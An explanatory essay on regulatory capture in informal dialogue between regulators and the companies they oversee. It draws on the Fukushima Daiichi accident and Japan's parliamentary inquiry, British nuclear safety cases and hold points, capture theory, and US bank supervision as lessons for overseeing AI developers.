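# Regulatory capture in close dialogue between developers and regulators: lessons from Fukushima for AI oversight

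## Regulatory dialogue and the Fukushima accident

Regulatory dialogue is the continuing contact between a regulator and a company it oversees, outside formal applications and rulings. It includes meetings, telephone calls, early looks at drafts and informal advice. Nuclear regulators depend on it, and some proposals for overseeing developers of advanced AI would copy the practice. It also carries a risk of regulatory capture, in which an industry steers its own regulation toward its interest and away from the public's. In March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami disabled the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power plant in Japan. A Japanese parliamentary inquiry looked closely at how the plant's owner had dealt with the agencies that oversaw it, and applied the term "regulatory capture" to the country's own case.

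### Why nuclear regulators and companies talk

A company that runs a nuclear plant knows it better than any official can. Its engineers have the drawings, the maintenance records and daily experience of the equipment, and the regulator has to get most of its facts from them. The Japanese government's Investigation Committee on the Accident at Fukushima Nuclear Power Stations had many criticisms of the operator of Fukushima Daiichi. Yet in its *Executive Summary of the Final Report* (2012), it concluded that the operator should make the first decisions in an emergency, because it has the best view of the site and the technical knowledge, and that officials should give orders only if the operator responds badly.

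Rules that set goals increase the need for dialogue between companies and regulators. In Britain, nobody may install or operate a power reactor without a nuclear site licence from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), the country's nuclear regulator. The company that holds the licence, called the licensee or operator, is responsible for the facility's safety. According to ONR's *Licensing nuclear installations* (2026), a licence typically carries 36 standard conditions, most of which set a goal and leave the company to work out how to meet it. Condition 36, for instance, requires the licensee to maintain adequate money and staff for safe operation. The company also has a general legal duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable, which means weighing the cost of each further precaution against the safety it adds. Because the rules do not specify the answer, the company has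 to propose one, and it would like to know early whether the regulator will accept it.

The company makes its proposal in a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Aviation and defence also use safety cases, and Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, recommend them to AI developers. As they describe the method, reviewers presume a system unsafe until the argument convinces them otherwise. In Britain the licensee owns the safety case because it carries the legal duty, and the regulator assesses it. Under ONR's *Safety cases*, an early design needs little more than claims, principles and a statement of intent, while a working plant needs developed arguments backed by evidence. One symptom of a poor safety case that ONR describes to its inspectors is a "good news culture", in which the writers assume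 the plant is safe and play down or argue away whatever is difficult or uncertain.

A mistake in a nuclear plant costs far less to correct during design than after it is built, and a poor choice during construction can permanently rule out safer options. British inspectors may therefore control building work that poses no radiological danger yet. Contact begins even earlier, before the regulator has anything to rule on. A prospective licensee can ask for what the regulator calls early engagement, which opens with a one-day meeting. The company presents its technology and plans, and the regulators explain the system and point out risks to the project. More detailed advice can follow. The company pays for the regulator's time, and the aim is an application that is "right first time".

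The contact then continues for decades. ONR expects that a power reactor may run for 60 years or more and then take decades to decommission. According to the UK government's *10th CNS UK national report*, prepared under the Convention on Nuclear Safety, only three companies hold the site licences for the country's nuclear installations. So the same few organisations deal with one another throughout their staff's careers.

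### Formal acts and informal contact

The formal acts in this relationship are easy to identify, such as a company's application, the regulator's decision to grant or refuse it, and an inspector's report. The distinction is clearer still in Britain, where ONR's *Licence condition handbook* defines any approval, consent or other formal communication between regulator and licensee as a written document. Much less of a record remains of informal contact, such as a working-level meeting, a phone call, the sharing of an unfinished draft, or an inspector's hint that a certain design would probably be acceptable.

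In practice, dialogue and formal assessment overlap. A British licensee must periodically review the safety of its plant and submit the result to the regulator, ONR. In ONR's typical programme for a high-hazard site, the two sides may discuss the scope of the review about two years before the submission. About a year before the submission, ONR tells the licensee which problems it expects. ONR makes its formal decision roughly a year after the submission, by which time the two sides may have been discussing the review for three years.

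The regulator's strongest tool is the hold point, a stage that a company may not pass until the regulator agrees. Typical hold points for a new reactor come before the first structural concrete, before nuclear fuel arrives on site and before the first sustained chain reaction. At each one, the licensee submits the safety case for the next step and waits. Sizewell C, a power station project on the English coast, is one example. According to BEC Business Cluster's *ONR grants nuclear site licence for Sizewell C*, a repost of the regulator's announcement, the company still needed permission to begin nuclear construction after it received its licence, and would need permission again at later key stages, up to commercial operation and beyond.

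ONR's *Nuclear Safety Permissioning* (2023) describes two kinds of hold point. Inspectors can impose a hold point using their legal powers under the licence conditions, and a licensee that ignores it commits an offence. Because this route is inflexible and often unnecessary, inspectors also use hold points that the licensee has agreed to write into its own procedures. These have no statutory basis, but the regulator can fall back on its legal powers if the licensee disregards one. For work of lower safety significance, an e-mail or meeting minutes may be enough to set or release such a hold point, although the inspector must still record the reasons. Much of the everyday control over a British nuclear site therefore rests on arrangements that the company drew up and the regulator found adequate.

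ONR's guidance warns that inspectors who engage too early, too often or routinely in large numbers can distract the company and interfere with its internal checks. The company may also wrongly assume that the regulator has accepted an immature proposal, and the regulator's independence can suffer. The guidance therefore calls for both sides to agree on specific outcomes before they meet. A licensee should normally submit a safety case only after its own final committee has approved it. If inspectors take an early copy to save time, they should give no feedback until the formal version arrives. The guidance alone does not show how closely inspectors follow it.

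### Japan's nuclear institutions before 2011

Japan had the same kinds of parties, arranged differently. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), a private company with a regional monopoly, owned and operated Fukushima Daiichi and was therefore the licensee. In *10-year Investigation Commission on the Fukushima Nuclear Accident*, the report of an independent follow-up investigation, the political scientist Kazuto Suzuki describes the framework as "national policy/private operation", in which the state pursued nuclear power as a national goal and private utilities built and ran the plants. TEPCO and the nine other regional utilities belonged to the Federation of Electric Power Companies (FEPC), which dates from 1952. They used it to cooperate with one another and to negotiate with their regulators.

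The Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) was the regulator that dealt directly with the plants. The government created it in 2001, during a general reorganisation of the ministries, and placed it inside the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI). NISA's officials worked there under the same minister as the officials whose job was to promote nuclear power. The British regulator, by comparison, is a separate statutory corporation. A technical body, the Japan Nuclear Energy Safety Organization, worked alongside NISA.

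A second body, the Nuclear Safety Commission (NSC), sat outside METI, under the Cabinet Office. It was responsible for overseeing both the regulators and the operators, as a double check on NISA's work. According to Suzuki's summary of the first independent investigation, the pairing of NISA and the NSC was one of several overlapping divisions of authority that made the rules rigid and the responsibilities unclear, which left the power companies inadequately regulated.

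### The accident of 11 March 2011

According to the parliamentary inquiry's report, *The official report of The Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission* (NAIIC, 2012), the magnitude 9.0 earthquake struck at 14:46. Reactors 1, 2 and 3 at Fukushima Daiichi were running and shut down automatically; reactors 4, 5 and 6 were already out of service for inspection. A reactor still produces heat from radioactive decay after it shuts down, and the plant relied heavily on electricity to cool and monitor the cores. The shaking had cut the supply from the grid, so the emergency diesel generators started. The tsunami peaked at the plant at 15:37. Seawater rose to about 14 metres above sea level, while the reactor buildings stood at about 10 metres. It flooded the generators, the switchgear that distributes power and the pumps that draw in cooling water. Reactors 1, 2 and 4 lost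 all power, including their batteries. Reactor 3 kept its batteries until before dawn on 13 March. Engineers call the loss of all alternating current, from the grid and from a plant's own generators, a station blackout.

Staff worked with flashlights and without most of their instruments, and they could not restore cooling in time. According to TEPCO's later analysis, the core of reactor 1 began to be damaged at about 18:50 on the first evening. Reactor 3 followed on the morning of 13 March and reactor 2 on the evening of 14 March. Hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings of reactors 1, 3 and 4. This was a severe accident, one that exceeds what a plant was designed to withstand and damages the reactor core. It reached level 7, the highest on the international scale. NAIIC estimated that about 150,000 people had to evacuate, while Suzuki gives a peak of 160,000. Suzuki writes that nobody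 died of direct radiation exposure. But by March 2020, deaths in Fukushima Prefecture related to the earthquake and the evacuation had reached 2,301.

### The parliament's inquiry

Several groups investigated the accident, including TEPCO, which examined its own conduct, and a committee of the Atomic Energy Society of Japan. The government's Investigation Committee, which the Cabinet set up in May 2011, interviewed 772 people. The first independent investigation could not get TEPCO's cooperation, so its members never heard from the company's executives or the staff who responded to the accident.

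In the autumn of 2011, Japan's parliament, the Diet, passed an Act to create an inquiry with stronger powers, the Fukushima Nuclear Accident Independent Investigation Commission (NAIIC). It was the first independent commission in the history of Japan's constitutional government. It answered to the Diet, which kept it separate from the ministries it had to judge. Its members could request documents and, if a request failed, ask the Diet to use its own investigative powers to obtain them. NISA left several of their requests unanswered, and they obtained some of the evidence on its dealings with the operators only by invoking the Diet's authority.

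The commission's mandate covered the direct and indirect causes of the accident, the emergency response, and the history of decisions and approvals in nuclear policy. It also included recommending how the responsible agencies should be organised. The relationship between TEPCO and its regulators was therefore within the commission's remit. Kiyoshi Kurokawa, a physician and former president of the Science Council of Japan, became chair in December 2011. The nine other members included a seismologist, a former chief prosecutor, a science journalist and the head of the commerce society in Okuma, one of the towns beside the plant.

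The commission worked for about six months. NAIIC reports more than 900 hours of hearings and interviews with 1,167 people, nine visits to nuclear plants and three missions abroad. It chose its witnesses mainly from people who had held responsible positions in the government, TEPCO and the regulators at the time of the accident. Naoto Kan, then prime minister, and Masataka Shimizu, then TEPCO's president, both testified. The commission held 19 meetings and broadcast all but the first online, in Japanese and English. It also received 10,633 replies to a survey of residents.

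The commission left some questions out of its investigation, including the future of nuclear power in Japan and the restart of idle reactors. No one could inspect most of the damaged equipment because it lay inside containers too radioactive to enter, so parts of the accident's physical course remained uncertain, including whether the earthquake had damaged reactor 1 before the tsunami arrived. The dealings between the company and its regulators were easier to reconstruct. Witnesses had experienced them firsthand, and although many had reputations to protect, the commission could compare their testimony with the documents it had extracted.

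## What regulatory capture is and how it can be recognised

NAIIC described the relationship between TEPCO and its regulators as regulatory capture. The idea is American and older than nuclear power. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer who soon became US attorney general, advised a railroad president not to seek the repeal of the law behind the Interstate Commerce Commission, the federal railroad regulator. Olney wrote that the commission satisfied the public's demand for supervision while supervising almost nothing, and that as it aged it would lean further toward the railroads' view and become "a sort of barrier between the railroad corporations and the people". Carpenter and Moss (2014) point out in their edited collection, *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, that scholars have quoted this letter ever since as proof of capture. The letter is evidence only that one lawyer with a stake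 in the matter predicted capture.

### The ageing agency and the purchased rule

Olney's letter influenced the political scientist Marver Bernstein, whose *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955) has a chapter on the "life cycle" of regulatory commissions. *A Representative Legislature and Regulatory Agency Capture* (Weingast, 1978) sets out the steps of the life-cycle theory. A reform movement presses politicians to create an agency, which at first serves the movement's members. Then the movement fades, leaving the industry as the only group that rewards politicians for what the agency does. Politicians therefore listen to the industry, and the agency ends up working on its behalf, even if nobody takes a bribe.

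The theory predicts that agencies grow more rigid and more captured with age. *Regulatory Administration and Organizational Rigidity* (Meier and Plumlee, 1978) followed eight agencies over their entire lifetimes, and its results went against this prediction.

The economist George Stigler gave a blunter account in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), writing that, as a rule, regulation is "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily ...". The state can coerce, which no company can, and an industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold back substitute products and fix prices. Stigler thought that industries usually prefer control over entry to cash, because they would have to share a subsidy with every newcomer it attracted. In his example from the early 1930s, railroads faced new competition from trucks, and every state limited the trucks'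 size and weight. Texas and Louisiana allowed a payload of only 7,000 pounds on trucks that served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but 14,000 pounds on trucks that served just one. Across the country, the limits tended to be looser where railroads carried freight over long distances, on which trucks posed little threat.

Scholars now treat Stigler's article as the founding text on capture, but it never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese note in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*. A serious weakness of its method is that Stigler inferred a rule's purpose from its effects, so if an industry gained, he concluded that the rule was meant to benefit it. Weingast objected that an agency built for an industry and one that drifted toward it look the same at any one moment, so researchers have to track who benefits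 over the agency's whole life to tell them apart. Some agencies helped consumers from the start, contrary to Stigler's account, and some returned to favouring consumers after years of favouring producers, which the life-cycle theory does not allow. Weingast proposed that agencies return to favouring consumers when enough voters start to care again, and tested the idea on budgets in five areas of regulation, including nuclear power. It fitted better than either rival theory in every area except food and drugs, though Weingast called the results preliminary.

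When Dal Bó reviewed the field in *Regulatory Capture* (2006), economists had modelled many kinds of influence, including the movement of staff between agencies and companies, lobbying that works by supplying information, and coercive pressure. But Dal Bó found that evidence on the causes and consequences of capture was "scarce". Moss and Carpenter quote this verdict in *A Focus on Evidence and Prevention*, the closing chapter of their collection, and consider it still broadly correct.

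### An exact definition

Carpenter and Moss define regulatory capture as a process in which an industry deliberately turns regulation, "in law or application", away from the public interest and towards its own. The shift must be consistent or repeated, and the term covers both the process and its result.

The phrase "in law or application" means that an industry can capture a legislature that writes a weak statute as well as an agency that enforces a good one weakly. One bad decision is not enough, because the pattern has to be consistent or repeated. Benefiting from a rule is not in itself capture, because the benefit could be a coincidence, a mistake or a by-product of a rule that also serves the public. Carpenter and Moss focus on industry because it has a special position in regulation, but they accept that others, such as a labour union, could also capture regulation.

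Moss and Carpenter treat capture as a matter of degree. Under weak capture, industry influence reduces the good that regulation does, but the public is still better off than with no regulation. Under strong capture, the public would be better off if the government abolished or completely replaced the regulation. They express this as an inequality. Let B be the benefits of a regulation, K its costs, C the loss that capture causes, and η the smallest net benefit that would justify having the regulation, which may be zero. Capture is strong when C is greater than B − K − η, and weak when it is smaller.

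Suppose that a regulation brings benefits of 100 at a cost of 60, and that η is zero. Capture that destroys 30 of the benefits is weak, and capture that destroys 50 is strong. If the benefits were 1,000, capture that destroyed 600 would still count as weak. Weak capture can therefore do great harm when a regulator is responsible for preventing a very large accident. Moss and Carpenter separately classify capture as pervasive or limited, according to how far an industry has bent the regulation. They expect the two scales to go together in practice. They suspect that strong or pervasive capture is rare, but their evidence comes mostly from American agencies.

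### Two different charges

People who complain of capture may mean either of two opposite things. Stigler objected to rules that shut out competitors, which Carpenter and Moss call entry-barrier capture. After an oil spill or a reactor accident, the complaint is usually that oversight was too lenient to protect the public. Carpenter and Moss call this corrosive capture, and define it as an industry making regulation less strict, in its wording, application or enforcement, than the legislature intended or the public interest would recommend.

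Signs of entry-barrier capture are too many rules and established companies that defend them, while signs of corrosive capture are too few rules or weak enforcement. The usual remedies are also opposite, since abolishing the rules would remove an entry barrier but would complete the deregulation that corrosive capture began.

The judge and legal scholar Richard Posner, in a chapter of the same collection, argues that the word "capture" is no longer useful, because companies now mostly try to weaken regulation rather than use it against rivals. Moss and Carpenter agree about the change but keep the word, under their broader definition. A single rule can also attract both complaints. The economist Sam Peltzman, according to Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), gives the example of the American requirement that companies prove new drugs safe and effective. The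 rule may well be good for health on balance, but large firms can bear its cost far more easily than small innovators can.

In the Fukushima case, regulators are accused of leniency. *Examining Regulatory Capture* (Kurokawa and Ninomiya, 2018), co-written by the inquiry's chairman, describes regulators who served the nuclear industry's interests when they should have protected public safety. It cites Stigler's article for the term, although that article is mainly about how industries keep out their rivals. The charge that regulation protects established companies from rivals is also common in debates about AI. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026), for instance, warns that the largest technology companies will shape new rules in ways that entrench them. A regulator in close dialogue with a company could err either way, but the danger to public safety lies in leniency, so from here on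 "capture" without a qualifier means the lenient kind.

### Capture without bribes or job offers

James Kwak's chapter in the collection describes cultural capture, in which regulators come to share the outlook of the people they oversee. They find the industry's worldview so persuasive that they sincerely believe the industry's agenda is the best way to serve the public. In *Regulatory capture's third face of power*, Li (2023) develops a similar cultural account from fieldwork on the digital trade provisions of international agreements.

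Safety regulators may be especially open to capture. In a later article, *The Regulatory Process*, Bernstein observed that when an agency exists to protect health and safety, its idea of the public interest tends to grow close to the company's business interest. His example was the Atomic Energy Commission, which then regulated American nuclear power. "No firm wants to construct an unsafe nuclear reactor," he wrote. He added that when a technology is new and changing fast, the line between regulating and promoting it can blur or vanish. Because the company and the public both want safety, it is easy to overlook that they may disagree about how much safety is worth paying for.

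Companies can also gain control over an agency's decisions by giving it more technical material than it can process, which the legal scholar Wendy Wagner calls "information capture". Information dependence is broader. It means that a regulator relies on a company for the facts and expertise it needs to judge that company, as every nuclear regulator does to some extent. Nolan McCarty, in the same collection as Kwak, uses a theoretical model to show that policy in complex fields can appear to favour an industry even when regulators are pursuing the public interest, because they need the industry's specialised information. The outcome may still be better for the public than banning the activity or leaving it unregulated.

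Carpenter and Moss require intent for cultural capture, as for any other kind. Companies must have set out to change how regulators think. If opinion has moved toward an industry for other reasons, they do not count it as capture, even if the public suffers. A law-journal article, *Regulatory Capture: Sources and Solutions*, instead defines capture by the regulator's attitude. On this view, a captured regulator is passive, lacks curiosity, and is constantly "being persuaded", more by who is speaking than by the merits of the argument. A regulator can become captured in this sense through its own inaction, without any effort by the company.

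### What capture is not

Bribery is one way to capture a regulator, but bribery and capture can each occur without the other. An inspector who takes money once to overlook a cracked pipe commits a crime but does not change the agency's policy, and an agency can favour an industry for decades without any official taking a bribe. Moss and Carpenter think that regulators in the United States are seldom bought outright, and that unspoken exchanges, such as favourable treatment in the hope of a later job, are more typical.

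An agency can also be lenient because it lacks staff or skill. The cause then lies with whoever sets its budget and hires its people. If the industry lobbied to keep that budget small, the case starts to look like capture.

Regulators may be lenient because politicians told them to be. After the Deepwater Horizon oil spill of 2010, many commentators called the Minerals Management Service, which oversaw offshore drilling, a captured agency. Christopher Carrigan studied the agency and found some industry influence, but he also found that voters and elected legislators had pushed it toward the industry and given it potentially incompatible aims. Sanford Gordon and Catherine Hafer found that political appointees at the American mine safety agency measurably changed the regulators' actions, beyond the effect of the industry's influence.

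Finally, a regulator may side with a company because the company is right. In 1927 the Federal Radio Commission, the American broadcasting regulator, refused to widen the band of frequencies open to radio stations. Writers have long cited this as a classic case of capture, since a narrow band kept out new competitors. David Moss and Jonathan Decker examined the records and found essentially no evidence of capture. Listeners and manufacturers had wanted the same decision as the broadcasters, because it kept receivers cheap and reception good.

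### The standard of proof

Anyone who alleges capture, according to Carpenter and Moss, should establish three things.

Anyone who alleges capture must first give an account of the public interest that others can refute. Carpenter and Moss do not choose among the possible accounts, which include the repeated choices of democratic majorities and the calculations of welfare economics. In ProMarket, Carpenter suggests taking the public interest from statutes that the legislature has passed and the courts have upheld. This gives the accuser a fixed standard, such as the British duty to reduce risks as far as is reasonably practicable. The approach fails if the industry captured the legislature and got a weak statute.

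Next, the accuser must show that policy moved away from that standard and toward the industry's interest. This is harder for leniency than for entry barriers. A trucking limit is written into statute, but a lenient regulator's policy consists largely of rules it never wrote and questions it never asked. The accuser therefore needs a comparison, such as the regulator's earlier drafts or what regulators elsewhere do.

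The last requirement is evidence that the industry intentionally acted to bring about the shift, and that its action was effective enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it. A motive is not enough, since every company has reason to want lighter regulation, and neither is the industry's satisfaction with the result. The economist Kip Viscusi noticed that large American textile firms stopped asking for changes to a rule on cotton dust once they had complied with it, and inferred that they valued the rule as a barrier to newcomers. Carpenter and Moss reply that the rule could have lasted because of inertia, because American institutions make any law hard to change, or because the public liked it.

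This test is very demanding. Carpenter and Moss name one American case that probably comes closest to passing it, the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled entry to the airline industry and, according to Stigler, had not let in any new trunk airlines since its creation in 1938. Even there, they say, proof of the industry's action and intent is still hard to find. They admit that requiring intent may lead them to miss real cases, and accept this because they think false diagnoses are far more common.

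Carpenter and Moss's definition of capture is ambiguous in a way that matters for safety regulation. In explaining it, they say that the industry must "knowingly" push regulation away from the public interest, but their test requires only that the industry intend to bring about the shift in policy. A company that sincerely believes its plant is safe, and lobbies hard against an expensive upgrade, meets the test but not the stricter wording. Most engineers and managers probably do believe their plants are safe, so few companies would meet the stricter wording. It is more useful to ask whether the company worked to get the lenient outcome, whatever it believed.

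### Three invented cases

Suppose a chemical company must test its emergency cooling pumps every month and asks the regulator to allow tests every three months. It submits ten years of records suggesting that the tests wear out the seals and cause most of the failures. The inspector finds the same pattern in records from other companies' plants and agrees. The looser rule will save the company money, but it also serves the public interest, because the pumps are now more likely to start when needed. Policy has not moved away from the public interest, so this is not capture. It is not capture on the attitude-based definition either, because the evidence persuaded the inspector and would have done so whoever had submitted it.

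A second company submits an 800-page study, based on a poor rainfall model, to argue that its plant does not need a higher flood wall. The agency's only flood specialist covers twelve sites and suspects an error, but cannot rebuild the model before the deadline, and the agency approves the study. The public is less safe, and policy has moved in the company's favour. But the company only argued its side, as applicants normally do, and a properly staffed agency would have caught the error. A single approval is also not a pattern. This is a staffing problem rather than capture, and the remedy is more specialists. It would be capture if the company had padded the study to bury the weak model, or if the industry had persuaded the legislature to cut the agency's budget, and such conduct kept recurring.

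At a third plant, an inspector meets the managers informally every month and keeps asking for the records of small gas leaks. After each request the managers become less friendly. They answer e-mails late, cancel a site visit and remark to the inspector's superior that relations used to be better. The inspector stops asking, and so does the inspector's successor. Nobody has paid anyone or given an order, and the agency has made no decision that a court or a journalist could examine.

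Whether this is capture under Carpenter and Moss's test depends on why the managers became less friendly. If they did it to stop the questions, the industry's action caused the shift. If they were merely busy, and the inspectors dropped the subject to avoid awkwardness, the test is not met because the industry did not act to cause the shift, although the attitude-based definition would still apply. The leaks go unexamined in both cases, and an outsider could hardly tell the two apart. The best evidence would be a written record of the requests and replies, which informal contact tends not to leave. The definition does not explain how ordinary meetings can bring inspectors to this point.

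### Is "capture" just a word for decisions people dislike?

The term "regulatory capture" is often used loosely. After the financial crisis of 2007–2009, commentators on the left and the right both blamed captured agencies, usually without much evidence. Li also criticises casual use of the term, and adds that social scientists themselves have struggled to identify how capture arises and persists. The accusation is easy to make because, as the economist Roger Noll explained, any regulation redistributes income, so a search for winners, and for organisations that represent them, is almost certain to succeed. Finding a winner is therefore not enough to show that an agency has been captured.

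The three-part test answers part of this objection, because an accusation of capture can fail it. The charges against the Federal Radio Commission and against the inspector who agreed to fewer pump tests both fail. If "capture" simply expressed disapproval, an accusation could not be shown to be wrong in this way.

But the test still depends partly on the critic's own values. Two people who disagree about how much a society should spend to prevent a rare flood will disagree about whether an agency that waived the flood wall moved away from the public interest, and evidence about meetings and e-mails will not resolve that. Critics can best guard against this by choosing the standard before looking at who gained, and by taking it from a source such as a statute or the agency's own published guidelines rather than from their own preferences. If an agency concluded in writing that a plant needed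 an upgrade, then dropped the matter after the company objected, a critic can call that a retreat without first deciding how safe plants ought to be.

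## How regular informal contact can lead to capture

In the invented gas-leak case, the inspector stops asking for records without ever deciding to serve the company. Critics of regulatory dialogue think such outcomes are common and that the dialogue helps cause them. Their argument has five premises. A regulator depends on the company for information. It gets candid information by promising to keep it confidential. It uses judgement where it might have applied fixed rules. Much of the dialogue leaves no record that anyone could check. Over the years, the staff on both sides come to share an outlook and a job market.

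None of these conditions alone makes a regulator lenient. The claim is that together they make it hard for an official to be strict, and easy to be lenient without anyone noticing. Every premise is open to a serious objection, and the evidence is uneven. The most detailed evidence comes from banking, where examiners deal with the same few companies for years, much as nuclear inspectors do.

### Dependence on the company for information

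A regulator can demand documents it knows exist, but it largely depends on people to volunteer information such as an engineer's private doubts about a pump. A company can stop volunteering this information without breaking any rule if its staff answer only the questions they are asked, and answer them late. Officials know that if they push hard on one problem, they may hear less about the next one.

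The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, reviewed research on bank regulators in *Large Bank Supervision* (2019). Some of the studies indicate that regulators come to value the relationships they build through repeated dealings and may avoid decisions that could damage those relationships.

But a regulator that keeps its distance still depends on the company for information. It reads reports that the company selected and wrote, and has fewer chances to notice what is missing, so it is easier to deceive. An inspector who spends time at a plant can ask unplanned questions, or hear from a maintenance crew what the managers left out of the report. On this view, dialogue reduces the regulator's dependence on the company for information, rather than causing it as critics claim.

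The objection is right about distance, but its case for contact depends on the regulator having more than one source. If every question goes through a liaison office, more meetings only give the regulator more of the company's chosen account, and the company can reward or punish the regulator by sharing more or less information. Contact makes the regulator less dependent on the company when inspectors can speak to anyone on the site and have the legal power to follow up what they hear.

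### Confidentiality in exchange for candour

Managers speak more freely when they know their words will not reach competitors, newspapers or people who might sue. Regulators therefore promise confidentiality, which also shuts out anyone who might notice that the regulator has become too lenient.

The legal scholar Rena Steinzor objected to this secrecy after the Deepwater Horizon spill, when Americans were considering the safety case system that Britain uses for North Sea oil platforms. Only company officials, regulators and, in limited circumstances, workers' representatives may read an entire British offshore safety case. In *Lessons from the North Sea* (2011), Steinzor argued that this confidentiality and the level of risk the British system tolerates both conflict with the letter and the spirit of American law. The American offshore regulator also had only 55 to 60 inspectors for 3,500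 facilities in the Gulf of Mexico, and she thought that even a minimally effective safety case system would need many times more. She doubted the advocates' claims for the system because a British study had found alarming neglect of the equipment that keeps North Sea platforms safe.

A confidential safety case is especially vulnerable to capture because the company writes both the standard and the evidence of meeting it. Outsiders such as trade unions and neighbours can check a plant against public rules, but if the safety case is secret, they do not know what the company promised and cannot tell whether the regulator accepted too little.

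Steinzor's critics can reply that the American system had just failed, and it did not use safety cases. Hopkins recounts in *Explaining "Safety Case"* that the presidential commission on the blowout dealt at length with the defects of the detailed rules the Minerals Management Service had enforced, and strongly recommended an approach similar to the North Sea's. Many commentators had called that agency captured, so published rules did not obviously protect it. The shortage of inspectors would also weaken any other system, since an inspector responsible for 60 platforms cannot properly check compliance with a rulebook either.

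Safety cases also do not have to be secret. A government could make companies publish them without the commercial and security details, though companies would then write with lawyers and journalists in mind, and the regulator would probably learn less. Steinzor's argument is therefore much stronger against confidentiality than against safety cases themselves.

### Judgement in place of fixed rules

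Regulators who set goals must judge whether a company has met them, and the company can try to influence that judgement in a way that it cannot influence a fixed numerical limit. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), the agency that GAO audited, supervises America's national banks. When its examiners find a weakness, they can make an informal recommendation, sometimes only orally, which the bank is free to ignore. They can also issue a "Matter Requiring Attention", a written notice to the bank's directors and senior managers. For the most severe problems, the OCC can take formal enforcement action, which it makes public.

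Bankers have a personal interest in where examiners place a problem on this scale. OCC officials and some examiners told GAO that banks may pay bonuses to managers who avoid supervisory actions. OCC policy forbids examiners to start with a recommendation when a problem already meets the criteria for a written notice. But GAO pointed out that because the OCC did not track recommendations, it could not be certain that examiners followed the policy. The OCC replied that banks do not have to act on recommendations, and that its internal reviews had found no misuse of them.

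Fixed rules have their own weaknesses. Companies learn to satisfy the wording, and an inspector who is worried about a plant can do little if it complies with an outdated rule. An inspector with discretion can act on a danger the rules don't cover. An industry can also capture the rules, as Stigler thought the railroads had done with the limits on trucks, and a bad statute may last much longer than a bad inspector. Discretion makes it easier for regulators to be too lenient but also to be properly strict, and which happens depends on the pressures on them.

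### Conversations without a record

GAO interviewed 69 of the OCC staff who supervised large banks. In 2018 their unit had about 720 examiners for 20 banks. Sixty-seven of those interviewed confirmed that they met bank officials regularly during examinations. Thirty-three said that their teams held a "pre-exit conference", which the OCC's formal guidance did not mention, to discuss findings and proposed corrections with the bank before sending the final letter. Six said that what they learned at this meeting could change the findings.

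The auditors then read the working papers from three examinations. Bank supervision is confidential, but GAO had the authority to see the files. They contained little, and none held minutes of a meeting with the bank. In two examinations, the final letter left out written notices that staff had proposed, and the papers did not explain how the team decided to leave them out. One set did mention that the bank had begun to fix the problem and that another regulator planned to look at it, which may have been a good reason. OCC policy also required teams to delete drafts. In one examination, the file name showed that the final letter was the ninth version, and the earlier ones were gone.

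Staff also told GAO that bankers sometimes bypassed the examiners and went to the OCC's executives. Six of the 69 said that some executives preferred to deal with the bank themselves and might not tell the examination team. The OCC did not require the executives to record these contacts.

OCC officials defended the practice, regarding conversations with banks as essential to understanding them and unrelated to capture. They said that the letters to banks fully explained the conclusions, and that writing up deliberations would take time and mean fewer examinations. A more general objection to keeping minutes is that they change what people say. A manager who would mention a doubt over coffee may say nothing if it will be recorded, or may wait until the note-taker has left.

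GAO reported weak controls but did not identify any decision that a bank had bought or otherwise improperly influenced. Its sample of three examinations was also tiny, and GAO did not present it as representative. The audit is still good evidence for the premise, because the records would have looked the same whether a decision was honest or captured. The OCC has since begun to require examiners to explain why they dropped a proposed notice, but, according to GAO, it still declines to track informal recommendations.

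### A shared outlook

Long contact can also lead to cultural capture. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the president of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine how its supervisors worked. Beim interviewed staff and reported that supervisors deferred too much to the banks they oversaw, and so were slower to look for problems and less forceful in pursuing them. One employee said they saw capture set in within three weeks of starting work at a bank.

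Five years later, a US senator raised the complaint again at a hearing on the same institution, describing troubling reports from former employees about its examination teams (*Senate Hearing 113-570*). Congress had by then given the Federal Reserve much more power over banks, but this had evidently not solved the problem.

Interviews like these are suggestive but limited evidence. Beim spoke to people who were explaining a disaster after the fact, and had no comparison group of more distant supervisors. According to Beim's report, staff were also afraid to contradict their superiors, which can happen in an agency that has no contact with industry.

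Makkai and Braithwaite (1992), in *In and Out of the Revolving Door*, tried to measure capture among Australian nursing home inspectors. They found that identifying with the industry, sympathising with homes' particular difficulties in meeting the standards, and lacking toughness about enforcement were three distinct forms of capture. An inspector can therefore sympathise with a struggling home and still enforce the rules against it.

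Inspectors who had been senior managers in the industry tended to be less tough. Inspectors who hoped to take an industry job in future tended to identify and sympathise with the industry more, but having worked in it before did not predict either attitude. The study is about attitudes, so it does not establish that the sympathetic inspectors let more homes off. It also cannot easily distinguish inspectors who became sympathetic because they hoped for an industry job from those who wanted one because they already liked the industry.

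Keeping examiners at a distance from the companies they oversee is the obvious remedy for a shared outlook, but that distance is hard to maintain. In 2013 an international review team told the OCC to move examiners out of the banks where practicable, partly because they could "get stale" and become too familiar with middle managers. The OCC began to do so but reversed course in 2017, when its head concluded that the move was not practical. A shared outlook may also be correct, as in the invented case of the pump tests, where the evidence supported the company.

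### A shared job market

Regulators' specialised knowledge is worth most to the companies they regulate, and informal contact is one way they hear about jobs there. Between 2015 and 2017, 86 departing OCC employees filled in a questionnaire because they were going to work for a bank or a related company. Of these, 59 had heard about the job through personal connections or an approach from bank officials, including some chief executives, and the other 27 had found it online.

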